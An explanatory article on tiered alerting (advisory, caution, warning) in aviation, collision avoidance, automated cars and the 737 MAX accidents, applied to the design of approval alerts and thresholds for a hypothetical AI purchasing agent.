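# Advisory, Caution and Warning Tiers in Automated Decision Systems

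## What are advisory, caution and warning tiers?

Advisory, caution and warning tiers are levels of alert, ordered from lowest to highest. An alert is any signal by which an automated system notifies a person that a condition needs attention. Each tier has its own threshold, look or sound, and expected response. Some systems add a final tier, a block, which stops the process. The tiers are meant to give a person time to decide before something consequential happens. Aircraft, prescribing software, chemical plants and trading systems all use some version of these tiers, but the meaning of a higher tier varies between them.

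### The definitions in aviation

Aviation defines these tiers unusually precisely. In the United States, the definitions come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Those for transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners, are in section 25.1322 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the current text, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, an alert's tier depends on how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. A warning is for a condition that requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come afterwards. An advisory requires awareness, but not necessarily immediately, and may require a later response.

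The proposal that led to this text, the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2009), gives an example of each tier. The crew gets a warning, "CONFIG RUDDER", if the rudder trim is off centre while the engines are at takeoff thrust. An autothrottle disconnect triggers a caution, and the failure of one fuel pump in a tank with redundant pumps triggers an advisory. American aviation documents use the three names fairly consistently, but they vary more in how they use the word "alert". The Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) lists some documents that apply it to nearly any indication meant for the pilot, including normal ones, and others that reserve it for unusual conditions.

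A caution and a warning differ only in how soon the crew must act, so the rule requires both to get the crew's attention through at least two senses, using some combination of sight, sound and touch. The stick shaker, for example, alerts the crew through touch by vibrating the control column. An advisory needs no second sense. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), puts advisories where the crew periodically looks for information. Cessna, the aircraft maker, accepted the two-sense requirement for warnings but did not think every caution needed it. The FAA kept the requirement for both, explaining in the preamble to the final rule, also titled *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), that the crew must know about a caution immediately too, and a second sense makes that more certain.

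Colour follows the tiers, less strictly at the bottom than at the top:

- red for warnings;
- amber or yellow for cautions;
- any colour except red or green for advisories.

Advisories cannot be green, because green usually signals that all is normal and an advisory by definition signals that something is not. They can be amber, although the draft rule would have banned this because two tiers in one colour are harder to tell apart at a glance. Boeing and Airbus replied that they knew of no incident or accident in which a crew had failed to distinguish a caution from an advisory, that displays have only so many usable colours, and that crews might not read some other colour as a sign of trouble. The FAA agreed and dropped the ban. In its guidance, the FAA still asks for a separate colour or, failing that, some other coding that makes the difference easy to see. Displays with only one colour,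 such as most head-up displays (which project flight data into the pilot's forward view), need other distinguishing marks, such as shape, size or position.

When several alerts arrive together, the most urgent comes first, and alerts are also ranked within each tier. Warnings that the FAA guidance calls time-critical, such as those for windshear or for ground that is too close, come before all others and form something like a fourth tier within the top one. A general alarm is too slow for these, because the pilot would have to look around for what set it off. Each therefore has its own voice message (such as "pull up") or tone, and a dedicated visual signal in front of each pilot.

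### What the 2010 revision changed

The older text of the rule took effect in 1977 and covered only coloured lights. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* assigned red to hazards that might need immediate correction, amber to a possible need for future correction, and green to safe operation. It used the word "advisory" in its title but did not define it. The FAA's 2010 revision, which took effect on January 3, 2011, extended the rule to sounds, text messages and touch. It defined all three tiers by the awareness and response they require from the crew, ranked them by priority, and added the requirement to alert the crew through a second sense. It also required manufacturers to give the crew enough information to identify the problem and work out what to do, and to limit the effects of false and needless alerts.

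The FAA's draft described a caution as needing a "less urgent" response. Boeing, the European regulator EASA and a private citizen asked the FAA to delete or define the phrase. The FAA replaced it with "subsequent", which means the response comes after awareness but does not specify how urgent it is.

The FAA based the revision on accident history and agreement within the industry. Its proposal cites a DC-9-82 that crashed shortly after takeoff from Detroit in August 1987, with 154 deaths. The takeoff warning system had failed to warn the crew that the aircraft was wrongly configured, and US accident investigators listed that failure as a contributing factor. The FAA estimated that the new rule would cost $7.7 million over twenty years and would break even if it prevented ten serious injuries. It thought the rule was extremely likely to do so, given how often confusion over alerts had contributed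 to accidents. This reasonably supports clear alerts, but it doesn't measure how much better three tiers work than two or one.

Congress has since barred the FAA from certifying a new transport aircraft type unless its alerting system distinguishes among warnings, cautions and advisories. The rule, in the section of the U.S. Code after *Pilot training requirements*, has applied since December 27, 2022, and exempts applications from before December 27, 2020.

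### Urgency, likelihood and severity

The aviation tiers rank alerts by urgency. Their definitions do not include how likely an alert is to be true, and the severity of the outcome matters only so far as it makes the alert more urgent.

Other fields use tiers to grade different things. In a likelihood alarm, the tiers show how strong the evidence is, so the lower tier means that the danger may be real and the higher tier means that it probably is. Many medical alerts are graded by severity. Prescribing software commonly sorts drug interactions by how badly the combination could hurt the patient, so a top-tier alert may concern a grave reaction that hardly any patient would have, or one that would take weeks to develop. Under the aviation definitions, the slow reaction might well be a caution or even an advisory.

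In practice the three scales often rise together, which is probably why people confuse them. But an alert can be high on one and low on another. When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, the alarm is urgent, because a fire would mean leaving immediately, and severe if true, but it is most likely wrong. A hairline crack in a storage tank may be certain and very serious but still allow a month for the repair.

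During the 2010 revision, Airbus asked for an exception for red failure flags on the main flight displays, which show that a reading has failed. It pointed out that some failures need an immediate response during certain operations but not others, and argued that the colour must always allow for the worst case. Under the exception, red would sometimes have meant "act now" and sometimes something closer to "this could be serious in different circumstances". The FAA refused. A pilot who sees such a flag has to work out which kind it is before acting, which slows the response and invites error. The FAA preferred to have logic in the alerting system that determines when an alert is appropriate. A later certification policy, published by EASA, counts failure flags on the primary flight display as part of the alerting function.

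The FAA was arguing from principle here, and in its answer to Airbus it cited no crew that such a flag had misled. Weather radar on the same flight deck is a counterexample. Red on its display marks heavier rain or snow, which is a kind of severity, and may also suggest a higher probability of dangerous turbulence, which is likelihood. The FAA allows this and reports that it has not interfered with alerting. A plausible reason is that pilots use the map to choose a route and don't mistake it for an alert, since a red patch does not by itself call for a response. Mixed meanings cause problems when the signals look alike, appear in the same place and call for different behaviour.

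### The vocabulary, with a purchasing agent

This now matters for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own. They run commands, move data between systems and spend money, and the usual safeguard is an approval gate, where the agent stops and waits for a person to approve. A bare approval gate has only one tier. A request to list the files in a folder and a request to delete them can appear in the same box with the same two buttons, so someone who has clicked yes forty times that morning has little to help them notice that the forty-first request matters. Graded tiers are an obvious thing to try, and aircraft designers have worked with them since at least 1977.

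In a hypothetical example, a company lets a software agent order up to $50,000 of supplies a day. That $50,000 is the limit, which the agent must not cross. A threshold is the value at which an alert of a given tier goes out. It is set short of the limit because an alert that arrives at the limit leaves nothing to decide. The company sets the advisory threshold at $30,000, the caution at $40,000 and the warning at $47,500. The block is at the limit itself, where the payment system refuses any order that would take the day's total past $50,000. The alerts go to a manager, who can cancel orders, postpone them or let the agent continue.

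A day is dangerous if the agent, without intervention, would commit more than $50,000 or try to. If 10 of the company's 250 working days are dangerous, the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous, is 4%. A false alarm is an alert on a day that is not dangerous. For example, the total passes $40,000 at three o'clock, the caution goes out, and the agent finishes at $43,000. A miss is a dangerous day that is not caught, and it matters whether the alerting system or the manager missed it. If a supplier confirms its orders a day late, the counter may show $38,000 when the agent has committed $52,000. No caution goes out and the block fails too, so the alerting system missed it. If the caution does go out and the manager dismisses it along with her other messages, she missed it.

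Predictive value is the share of a tier's alerts that are true. Over the invented year it might look like this:

| Tier | Threshold | What the manager has to do | Days with this alert | Dangerous days among them | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | $30,000 | Know; perhaps act later | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Caution | $40,000 | Know now; act soon | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Warning | $47,500 | Know now; act now | 12 | 9 | 75% |

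The caution is a better detector than its 27% predictive value suggests. It catches 9 of the 10 dangerous days (the tenth is the day of the late confirmations) and goes off on only 24 of the 240 harmless ones, or one in ten. But there are 24 harmless days for every dangerous one, so even this low rate produces more false alarms than true ones. If 100 of the 250 days were dangerous and the caution worked exactly as well, it would go off correctly on 90 days and falsely on 15, and its predictive value would be 86%. Predictive value therefore depends on the base rate of dangerous days as well as on the alerting system.

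The FAA guidance distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. It uses "false alert" more narrowly than the ordinary phrase, only for alerts caused by a fault in the alerting system or its sensors. A "nuisance alert" comes from a system that is working as designed, in a situation where the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary. If the counter books one invoice twice and triggers a caution, that is a false alert. Repairing the counter would prevent such alerts, but not the caution on the $43,000 day. That caution was a nuisance alert because the counter and threshold worked correctly but there was nothing for the manager to do.

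The table also shows how a manager could mistake a scale of urgency for a scale of likelihood. Predictive value rises from tier to tier, so a manager with a few months' experience might come to read "caution" as "probably nothing". She would be right on average, but the caution goes out at $40,000 whatever the hour, and reaching $40,000 at ten in the morning is far more likely to end in trouble than reaching it ten minutes before closing. If the company also started using amber for orders that look slightly suspicious, such as a $60 payment to an unknown supplier, she could no longer tell from the colour whether she had some time to decide or whether there might be nothing to decide. The first case calls for a plan for the afternoon's orders, and the second for a quick check on one supplier.

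## How does an alert give a person time to decide?

An alert gives a person time to decide only if it comes early enough for a response to take effect before the limit. The person has to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it, and the action then has to take effect. If the alert leaves less time than these five steps need together, the person may still act, but too late to make a difference.

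The decision window is the time between the alert and the last moment when a decision can still change the outcome. That moment comes before the limit, because it takes time to act and for the action to take effect. The person has to notice the alert, understand it and decide within the window.

The purchasing agent from the previous section sends a caution when it has committed $40,000 of its $50,000 daily limit. At $5,000 an hour, it would reach the limit two hours later. Cancelling an order takes the manager five minutes and the supplier needs another thirty to confirm, so she has 85 minutes after the caution to decide. If she checks her alerts once an hour and needs twenty minutes to find out what the agent has been buying, she may have only five minutes left. At $10,000 an hour, she would have to decide within 25 minutes of the caution, quite possibly before she had seen it. The warning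 at $47,500 comes too late for a cancellation even at the slower rate, since it leaves thirty minutes and a cancellation takes 35. By then she can only stop the agent, which works immediately. The time she has to decide therefore depends on what she can do about the problem as well as on when the alert goes out.

A mistake at an early step carries through to the later ones. *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I* describes plant operators who fail to notice important information on their displays and then misjudge the situation. More conspicuous displays or a lighter workload can help with that, but not with the problem of someone who understands the situation and has no means of acting on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that to intervene, a person must be able to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to carry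 it out. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of human control.

### Consent, veto and notice afterwards

The time a person has to decide also depends on what the system does while it waits for an answer. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts alone and determines whether to inform anyone. Levels five to seven differ in when the person hears about an action. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it announces the action in plenty of time for the person to stop it. At level seven, it does the whole job and then reports what it did.

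| Arrangement | What silence means | Actions it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (level five) | No: nothing happens | Hard to undo, safe to delay | Useful work stops while nobody answers |
| Veto (level six) | Yes, once the time runs out | Possible to undo at some cost, or costly to delay | An absent person counts as agreeing |
| Notice afterwards (level seven) | The action stands | Cheap to undo, or too urgent for a person | The report arrives too late to undo anything |

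The purchasing agent needs the manager's consent before paying a non-refundable deposit of $20,000. If she is in a meeting, the agent waits, and the usual result is a late order. If the supplier would cancel a $4,000 order for a small fee, the agent could notify her and place the order after an hour unless she objects. The agent can buy printer paper without asking and list it in the evening report, because she can send it back.

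Veto is probably the hardest arrangement to get right. When a manager doesn't object, the system can't tell whether she read the message and agreed or was on a plane and didn't see it. An hour's notice gives her a real chance to object only if she checks her messages more than once an hour. The company could start the countdown when she opens the message, but then the order would wait until she opened it, which is close to requiring her consent.

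Whether to act immediately or allow time for a decision depends on how the harm from a wrong action compares with the harm from a delay. Considering only whether the action can be undone is not enough, because waiting can be irreversible too. For example, a crew that climbs needlessly can descend again, but two aircraft on a collision course can't stop while someone considers a proposal.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied management by exception, which is similar to a veto. Aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths, and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. The subtitle calls this a dilemma because controllers who step in early have little evidence of trouble, but waiting for that evidence leaves them little time to deal with it.

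The best division of work between pilot and automation may also change as time runs out. Carlin, Schurr and Marecki (2012), in *ALARMS*, modelled this for future cockpits in a project for NASA. They gave each tier a response time: under forty seconds for a caution, ten to fifteen for a warning, and under ten for a "directive", an added top tier. Advisories had no critical deadline. They set their planning program to prefer leaving hazards to the pilot, but also to assume that the automation is faster. With two hazards and plenty of time, the program leaves both to the pilot. Close to the deadline, it passes the less important one to the automation, and it does this earlier during landing, when the model assumes that pilots are less efficient. Because the plans depend on the built-in preference for the pilot and cover only a few sample cases, they illustrate the trade-off but give no reliable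 figure for when a real cockpit should make the switch.

### Two alerts before a collision

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which explicitly divides the available time between two kinds of alert. It works independently of air traffic control by querying the transponders of nearby aircraft. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepares them for a possible order. A resolution advisory is the order, for example to climb, descend or level off. Despite its name, it does not belong to the lowest (advisory) tier, because the crew must respond at once.

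TCAS II measures how close another aircraft is mainly in seconds. The FAA's booklet on the system calls the measure tau, an approximation of the time to the aircraft's closest approach:

tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have a tau of 40 seconds. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, that is the threshold for a traffic advisory. Fifteen seconds later they are 5 miles apart and tau is 25 seconds, the threshold for a resolution advisory. The aircraft must also be close in altitude, or about to be. The thresholds vary with height, because longer ones give more protection but also produce more unnecessary alerts:

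| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None | – |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 10 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 15 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 15 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 13 s |

Tau alone fails when two aircraft drift together slowly. At half a mile apart and a closing speed of 20 knots, tau is 90 seconds, so it would trigger neither alert, even though a small turn could bring the aircraft together much sooner. TCAS II therefore also uses a minimum distance, which is 0.55 nautical miles for a resolution advisory between 5,000 and 10,000 feet.

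The ten to fifteen seconds between the alerts give the crew time to notice the other aircraft and understand the situation. According to FAA training slides, the aircraft appears on the traffic display as a solid amber circle. The crew look for it outside, but they must not leave their assigned path in response to a traffic advisory alone. Some pilots have done so anyway, relying only on the traffic display. This can disrupt the controller's plan and make the flight less safe.

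By the time the resolution advisory comes, the pilot has very little left to decide. The pilot follows it even if a controller has given a different instruction. The FAA allows exceptions if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight or if the crew can see the other aircraft and are sure they can stay clear of it. A crew that does not respond to the advisory takes over responsibility for separation.

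TCAS II assumes that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and build up to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. Suppose that two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and only one of them climbs. If its pilot starts after five seconds, the aircraft gains about 460 feet, more than the 350 feet of separation that TCAS II aims for in that altitude band. If the pilot starts after ten seconds, it gains about 340 feet, which is just short. The pilot therefore has a little over nine of the 25 seconds to decide and start the climb. If the other aircraft's movements make the first order ineffective, TCAS II strengthens or reverses it and allows only two and a half seconds for the response.

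The FAA estimates in its safety studies that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, though it also causes a few. That estimate depends on pilots responding as the system expects, which they haven't always done. Pilots disregarded most early resolution advisories that told them to reverse an existing climb or descent. Since version 7.0, when two equipped aircraft converge vertically from well-separated altitudes, TCAS II first limits their vertical speed, which is probably what the pilots already intended. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their resolution advisory.

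### Handing a car back to its driver

A pilot who gets a traffic advisory is already working in the cockpit, but the driver of an automated car may be doing something else. Immanuel Barshi distinguishes being "in the loop", or controlling a machine directly, from being "on the loop", or supervising automation that controls it. He argues that supervision works only if the person is ready to intervene.

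*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and control their speed within a lane, on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text limited them to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130. When the car approaches a situation it can't handle alone, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The cause may be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.

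The regulation is meant to shorten the time a driver needs to take control. When a transition demand begins, the car must switch off anything the driver was using on its built-in displays. It also operates the wipers, demister and lights the driver will need. The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It must escalate within four seconds and include a vibration if the car is moving. Except in a severe failure, the driver gets at least ten seconds to respond. In that time, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h.

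If the driver does not take over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It can slow to a stop in its lane or, if it has the capability, change lanes to reach the hard shoulder. The regulation doesn't let the car treat a lack of response as agreement to carry on, and waiting indefinitely would be dangerous at speed. The manoeuvre is much safer than having nobody drive, but it is a poor substitute for a driver who takes over in time, because a stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard.

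Some situations leave no time for a request. If only braking at 5 metres per second squared or harder would avoid a collision, the regulation classes the risk as imminent and provides for the car to perform an emergency manoeuvre itself. The driver can override the system at any time.

### Pilots who approved conflicting plans

A person can consent to an action without understanding it, even when the system does nothing until they answer. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with thirty Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions (clearances) from air traffic control. The automation proposed actions, which the pilots could approve or refuse.

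Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance contained incompatible goals. In others, the clearance was sound but the flight deck automation implemented it badly. The experiment also examined the effects of time pressure and display design.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the proposed actions. They had particular trouble detecting faults in how the automation carried out a clearance. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected, for example if a pilot approved a new altitude and the system also dropped a speed restriction. Olson and Sarter blame both poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting its behaviour.

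More time would have helped these pilots, but probably not enough. To notice an unrequested change, a pilot has to know what the system is about to do and compare it with what it should do. An extra minute would help little if the display shows only the change the pilot asked for. The experiment may even understate the problem, because every descent included a conflict, and pilots who rarely meet one would have less reason to look. However, the experiment tested one aircraft type, and a display that showed all of a proposal's effects might have made these conflicts much easier to catch.

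### The assumed response on the Boeing 737 MAX

Designers have to estimate how quickly people will respond, and the estimate can be wrong. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines such an estimate by comparing what Boeing had expected of pilots with what the crews faced in two crashes of the 737 MAX 8. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

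Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong. Each automatic movement could last about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the false reading persisted. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than twenty times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. Another pair of switches, on the control stand, would have cut MCAS off from the stabilizer motor.

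Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches. FAA guidance allowed this assumption. Boeing therefore rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed.

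Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which set off other alerts on the real flights. The captain's stick shaker vibrated, and messages showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. The Ethiopian crew also got a Master Caution, a general signal that something needs attention. Unlike the simulator pilots, who had one problem to recognise, the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to tackle first.

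On the aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault. After several automatic movements, the captain used the cutout switches, turned the system back on, and cut it off again when the problem returned. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and flight recorder data suggest that they used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the nose up. The data also suggest that the switches were on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS lowered the nose once more. Four months earlier, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a bad sensor reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure, but having the right procedure in the manual was evidently not enough.

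The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. It was working from preliminary accident reports, and three flights can't show how much of the delay came from the alerts and how much from training or the design of MCAS. It is much clearer that Boeing had not tested whether pilots would respond as it assumed under the conditions the failure would produce. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could trigger, and to develop better methods for checking how pilots respond.

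### What the alert has to say

To make an informed decision, a person needs to know what will happen, why the system flagged it, what they can still do and by when. American aviation rules require alerts to cover the problem and the response. They don't generally require alerts to give the deadline, although the tier indicates roughly how soon the person must act.

The alerts on the 737 MAX described symptoms. A message that the airspeed readings disagreed was accurate, but it did not indicate that the nose would go down again in five seconds or which switches would prevent it. The NTSB compares this with the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators found that that crew could not work out from a succession of failure messages that the airspeed probes were blocked, or connect the messages with the right procedure. The NTSB recommended design standards for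 diagnostic tools that would direct pilots to the most important action when several alerts arrive together.

Even an alert that contains an instruction can be misunderstood if it is poorly worded. TCAS II used to give some pilots the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to climb or descend more slowly, but several pilots increased their vertical speed and brought the aircraft closer together. Version 7.1 replaced this with "Level off, level off". The FAA acknowledges that levelling off is sometimes a stronger manoeuvre than necessary, but the designers accepted this to make the instruction unmistakable.

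The purchasing agent's three o'clock caution would be more useful if it gave more than the current spending of $40,000. It could add that the agent will reach $50,000 at about five at its current rate, and that it has committed $15,000 since noon, twice the usual amount. The manager also needs to know that she has until 4:25 to cancel the largest order, that she can stop the agent at any time, and that if she does nothing, the block will take effect at the limit.

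A message like that takes perhaps twenty seconds to read, which is fine for the manager but too long for a pilot who has nine seconds to begin a climb. TCAS II therefore gives the crew some of the information earlier. The traffic advisory shows them which aircraft to watch, and their training has taught them how quickly to respond, so the resolution advisory only has to give the manoeuvre.

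## Where should the thresholds between tiers be set?

A threshold should trigger an alert early enough for a person to respond, but not so readily that the alerts do more harm than they prevent. Designers can set it using the time a response takes, the harm done by needless questions and missed dangers, or the share of alerts that would be true. These methods can give conflicting thresholds. A caution that always leaves enough time to respond may cause several needless interruptions for every useful one. The designer then has to accept the interruptions, allow less time to respond, or find a better way to detect the danger.

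### Working backwards from the limit

When the danger is a number climbing towards a limit, the calculation is simple:

threshold = limit − (fastest rate of approach × time to respond and take effect)

Suppose the purchasing agent can spend at most $200 a minute, and the manager needs 20 minutes to see a caution, look into the orders and stop the agent. The agent can spend $4,000 in that time, so the caution should be set at $46,000, $4,000 below the $50,000 limit. If the agent can spend $400 a minute, the caution should be set at $42,000.

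Each tier calls for a different response, so the company can repeat the calculation for each tier. A manager who only has to press the stop button might need five minutes in all. Cancelling an order takes 35 minutes longer than stopping the agent.

| Tier | Response it must leave time for | Time needed | Threshold at $200 a minute | Threshold at $400 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Look into the orders and cancel one | 55 min | $39,000 | $28,000 |
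| Caution | Look into the orders and stop the agent | 20 min | $46,000 | $42,000 |
| Warning | Stop the agent | 5 min | $49,000 | $48,000 |

The formula uses the fastest spending rate because the agent reaches the limit mostly on days when it spends fast. If the company used the average rate of $80 a minute, it would set the caution at $48,400. On a day when the agent spends $200 a minute, the caution would then come eight minutes before the limit instead of 20.

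An earlier threshold produces more needless alerts, as the hypothetical year in the first section showed. Predictions also become less accurate over longer time spans. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, make this point about traffic displays meant to help pilots plan around other aircraft. These displays predict further ahead than TCAS II, and their alerts are less reliable because either aircraft has more time to change course.

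The company could instead calculate the time left at the current rate, much as TCAS II does, and send the caution when 20 minutes remain. On a slow day, at $50 a minute, the caution would go out at $49,000, and on many such days it would never go out. But if the agent then sped up to $200 a minute, the manager would have only five minutes. TCAS II addresses a similar weakness with a minimum distance, and the company could add a fixed caution at $48,000, which would guarantee her ten minutes at that speed.

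Both versions assume that spending climbs smoothly. A single $6,000 order could take the total from $45,900, just below the caution threshold, to $51,900, and allowing more time before the limit wouldn't prevent such a jump. The agent would have to add each proposed order to the total and check the result before buying.

### Keeping an alert from flickering

A value that hovers around a threshold can switch an alert on and off repeatedly. If the total reaches $46,050, drops to $45,950 after a $100 cancellation, and rises to $46,030 after an $80 order, the manager gets two cautions about one situation.

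A reset gap keeps an alert from repeatedly switching on and off when a total hovers near the threshold. For example, a caution might appear at $46,000 but clear only when the total falls below $45,000. The gap doesn't delay the first alert, but it leaves the caution on the screen for a while after the total has dropped below $46,000.

A minimum duration requires the condition to last for some time before the alert goes out. This suits measurements that fluctuate, such as the rate of spending, which one large order can triple for a minute. Drilling Metrics' *Designing real time drilling alerts that engineers will trust*, a vendor's guide for oil and gas drilling, describes a system that averages its evidence over time so that an isolated spike does not set off a pump failure alert. The guide adds that settings from one field will not necessarily work in others.

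Waiting to send an alert uses up part of the decision window. If the condition must last two minutes, the agent, at $200 a minute, can spend another $400 before the alert, so the company has to lower the caution threshold to $45,600 to keep the manager's 20 minutes. If a warning leaves only five minutes, a two-minute wait would take up 40% of them, so a reset gap is usually the better choice at the top tier.

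### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of a miss

Some dangers have no countdown. If the agent wants to pay an unknown supplier, the system has to determine whether the payment is suspicious enough to bother the manager with. That depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the action is dangerous;
- r, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches when asked;
- F, the cost of a false alarm, mainly the reviewer's time and the delay;
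- M, the cost of a miss.

If the system doesn't ask, the expected cost is pM. If it asks, there is a needless question when the action is safe, and the reviewer still misses some of the dangerous actions, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F + p(1 − r)M. Asking is cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + rM)

Suppose F is 1 and M is 50, so that one miss is as bad as fifty needless questions. If the reviewer catches every danger (r = 1), the system should ask when the probability of danger is above 1/51, or 2.0%. If the reviewer catches one danger in five (r = 0.2), the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1%.

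It may seem odd that a weaker reviewer should get fewer questions. The reason is that each question costs as much as before but prevents less harm. Take a payment with a 5% probability of danger:

| Reviewer | Expected cost of asking | Expected cost of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger | 0.95 | 2.50 |
| Catches one danger in five | 2.95 | 2.50 |

Not asking the weak reviewer is cheaper than asking, but it still costs more than twice as much as asking a good one. Even above the threshold, the weak reviewer helps little. At a 20% probability of danger, asking lowers the expected cost only from 10 to 8.8. Raising the threshold alone would save the reviewer's time but leave nearly all the danger in place, so the company also needs another safeguard. It could cap payments to new suppliers, hold the money for a day so that someone can recall it, or have a separate program check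 the supplier's bank details.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that r stays the same however many questions the reviewer gets. Reviewers tire, so a low threshold calculated for a perfect reviewer could generate enough questions to make the reviewer unreliable. The threshold would then be too low. The formula also assumes that the system's estimate of p is accurate, which is hard to check when people disagree about what is risky.

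The other assumptions are easier to relax. The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time when the danger is real, but including it moves the thresholds only to 2.0% and 10%. It also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a safe payment, but a company can add the average cost of such refusals to F. Finally, it treats all misses as equally costly, although one might lose a $60 payment and another a $20,000 deposit. If a miss costs 500 instead of 50, the thresholds fall to 0.2% for the perfect reviewer and 1.0% for the weak one, so a company that is unsure of M by a factor of ten is about as unsure of where to set the threshold.

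So far this gives one threshold, between asking and not asking. The same comparison can also place the boundary between two tiers, using the differences in their costs and catch rates:

p > (difference in F) ÷ (difference in F + difference in r × M)

Suppose the lower tier is a line in a daily log. Reading it places a burden of 0.05 on the manager and leads her to stop 30% of dangers in time. The upper tier is a question that interrupts her, which places a burden of 1 on her and leads her to stop 90%. With M at 50, the log is worth using above a probability of 0.3%, and the interruption is worth using instead of the log above 3.1%. Without the log, the interruption would be worthwhile above 2.2%, but between 2.2% and 3.1% the log does nearly as well with much less burden. Adding a low-burden lower tier therefore raises the right threshold for the tier above it.

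### Counting how many alerts would be true

A threshold that looks reasonable for one action can overwhelm a reviewer when the system applies it to thousands. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. A check catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe actions, which is about 500 false alerts. Only about 1.8% of its alerts then point to dangerous actions.

The company then adds a stricter upper threshold. It catches only 6 of the dangers, but it also flags only about 10 of the safe actions (0.1%). The upper tier therefore has about 16 alerts, of which 6 (37.5%) are true.

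| Group | Actions | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts from the first check | 508 | 9 | 1.8% |
| – of which upper tier | 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| – of which lower tier | 492 | 3 | 0.6% |
| No alert | 9,492 | 1 | 0.01% |

The upper tier is clearly worth a person's attention. The lower tier still contains 3 dangers among about 492 alerts, so the second threshold doesn't remove the work of reviewing them. At one minute per alert, that review would take more than eight hours, but skipping it would mean catching only 6 of the 9 dangers.

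The lower tier has a predictive value of 0.6%, and whether it is worth that work depends on the costs of needless questions and misses. With F at 1, M at 50 and a perfect reviewer, checking all 508 alerts costs about 499 in needless questions and prevents 450 in harm, so the company would do slightly better with no check. Checking only the upper tier costs 10 and prevents 300. Adding the lower tier costs another 489 and prevents another 150. If a miss costs 500, however, the lower tier prevents 1,500 for the same 489, so reviewing it is worthwhile.

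Averages can also mislead. The 1.8% for the first check combines a small group of alerts well above the 2.0% at which a question becomes worthwhile with a large group well below it, so the average being close to 2.0% doesn't mean that every alert is roughly a break-even case. A company with a lower tier like the large group could give it a cheaper review, such as a daily sample or a second automatic check. Some AI agents use a second check in a two-stage classifier.

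These figures are hard to estimate when dangers are rare. If the stricter check caught six of ten known dangers, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 26% to 88%. The company can estimate the false-alarm rate much more precisely because it has thousands of safe actions to count. A company that tunes a threshold on its own records is therefore likely to have a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate long before it has one of the catch rate.

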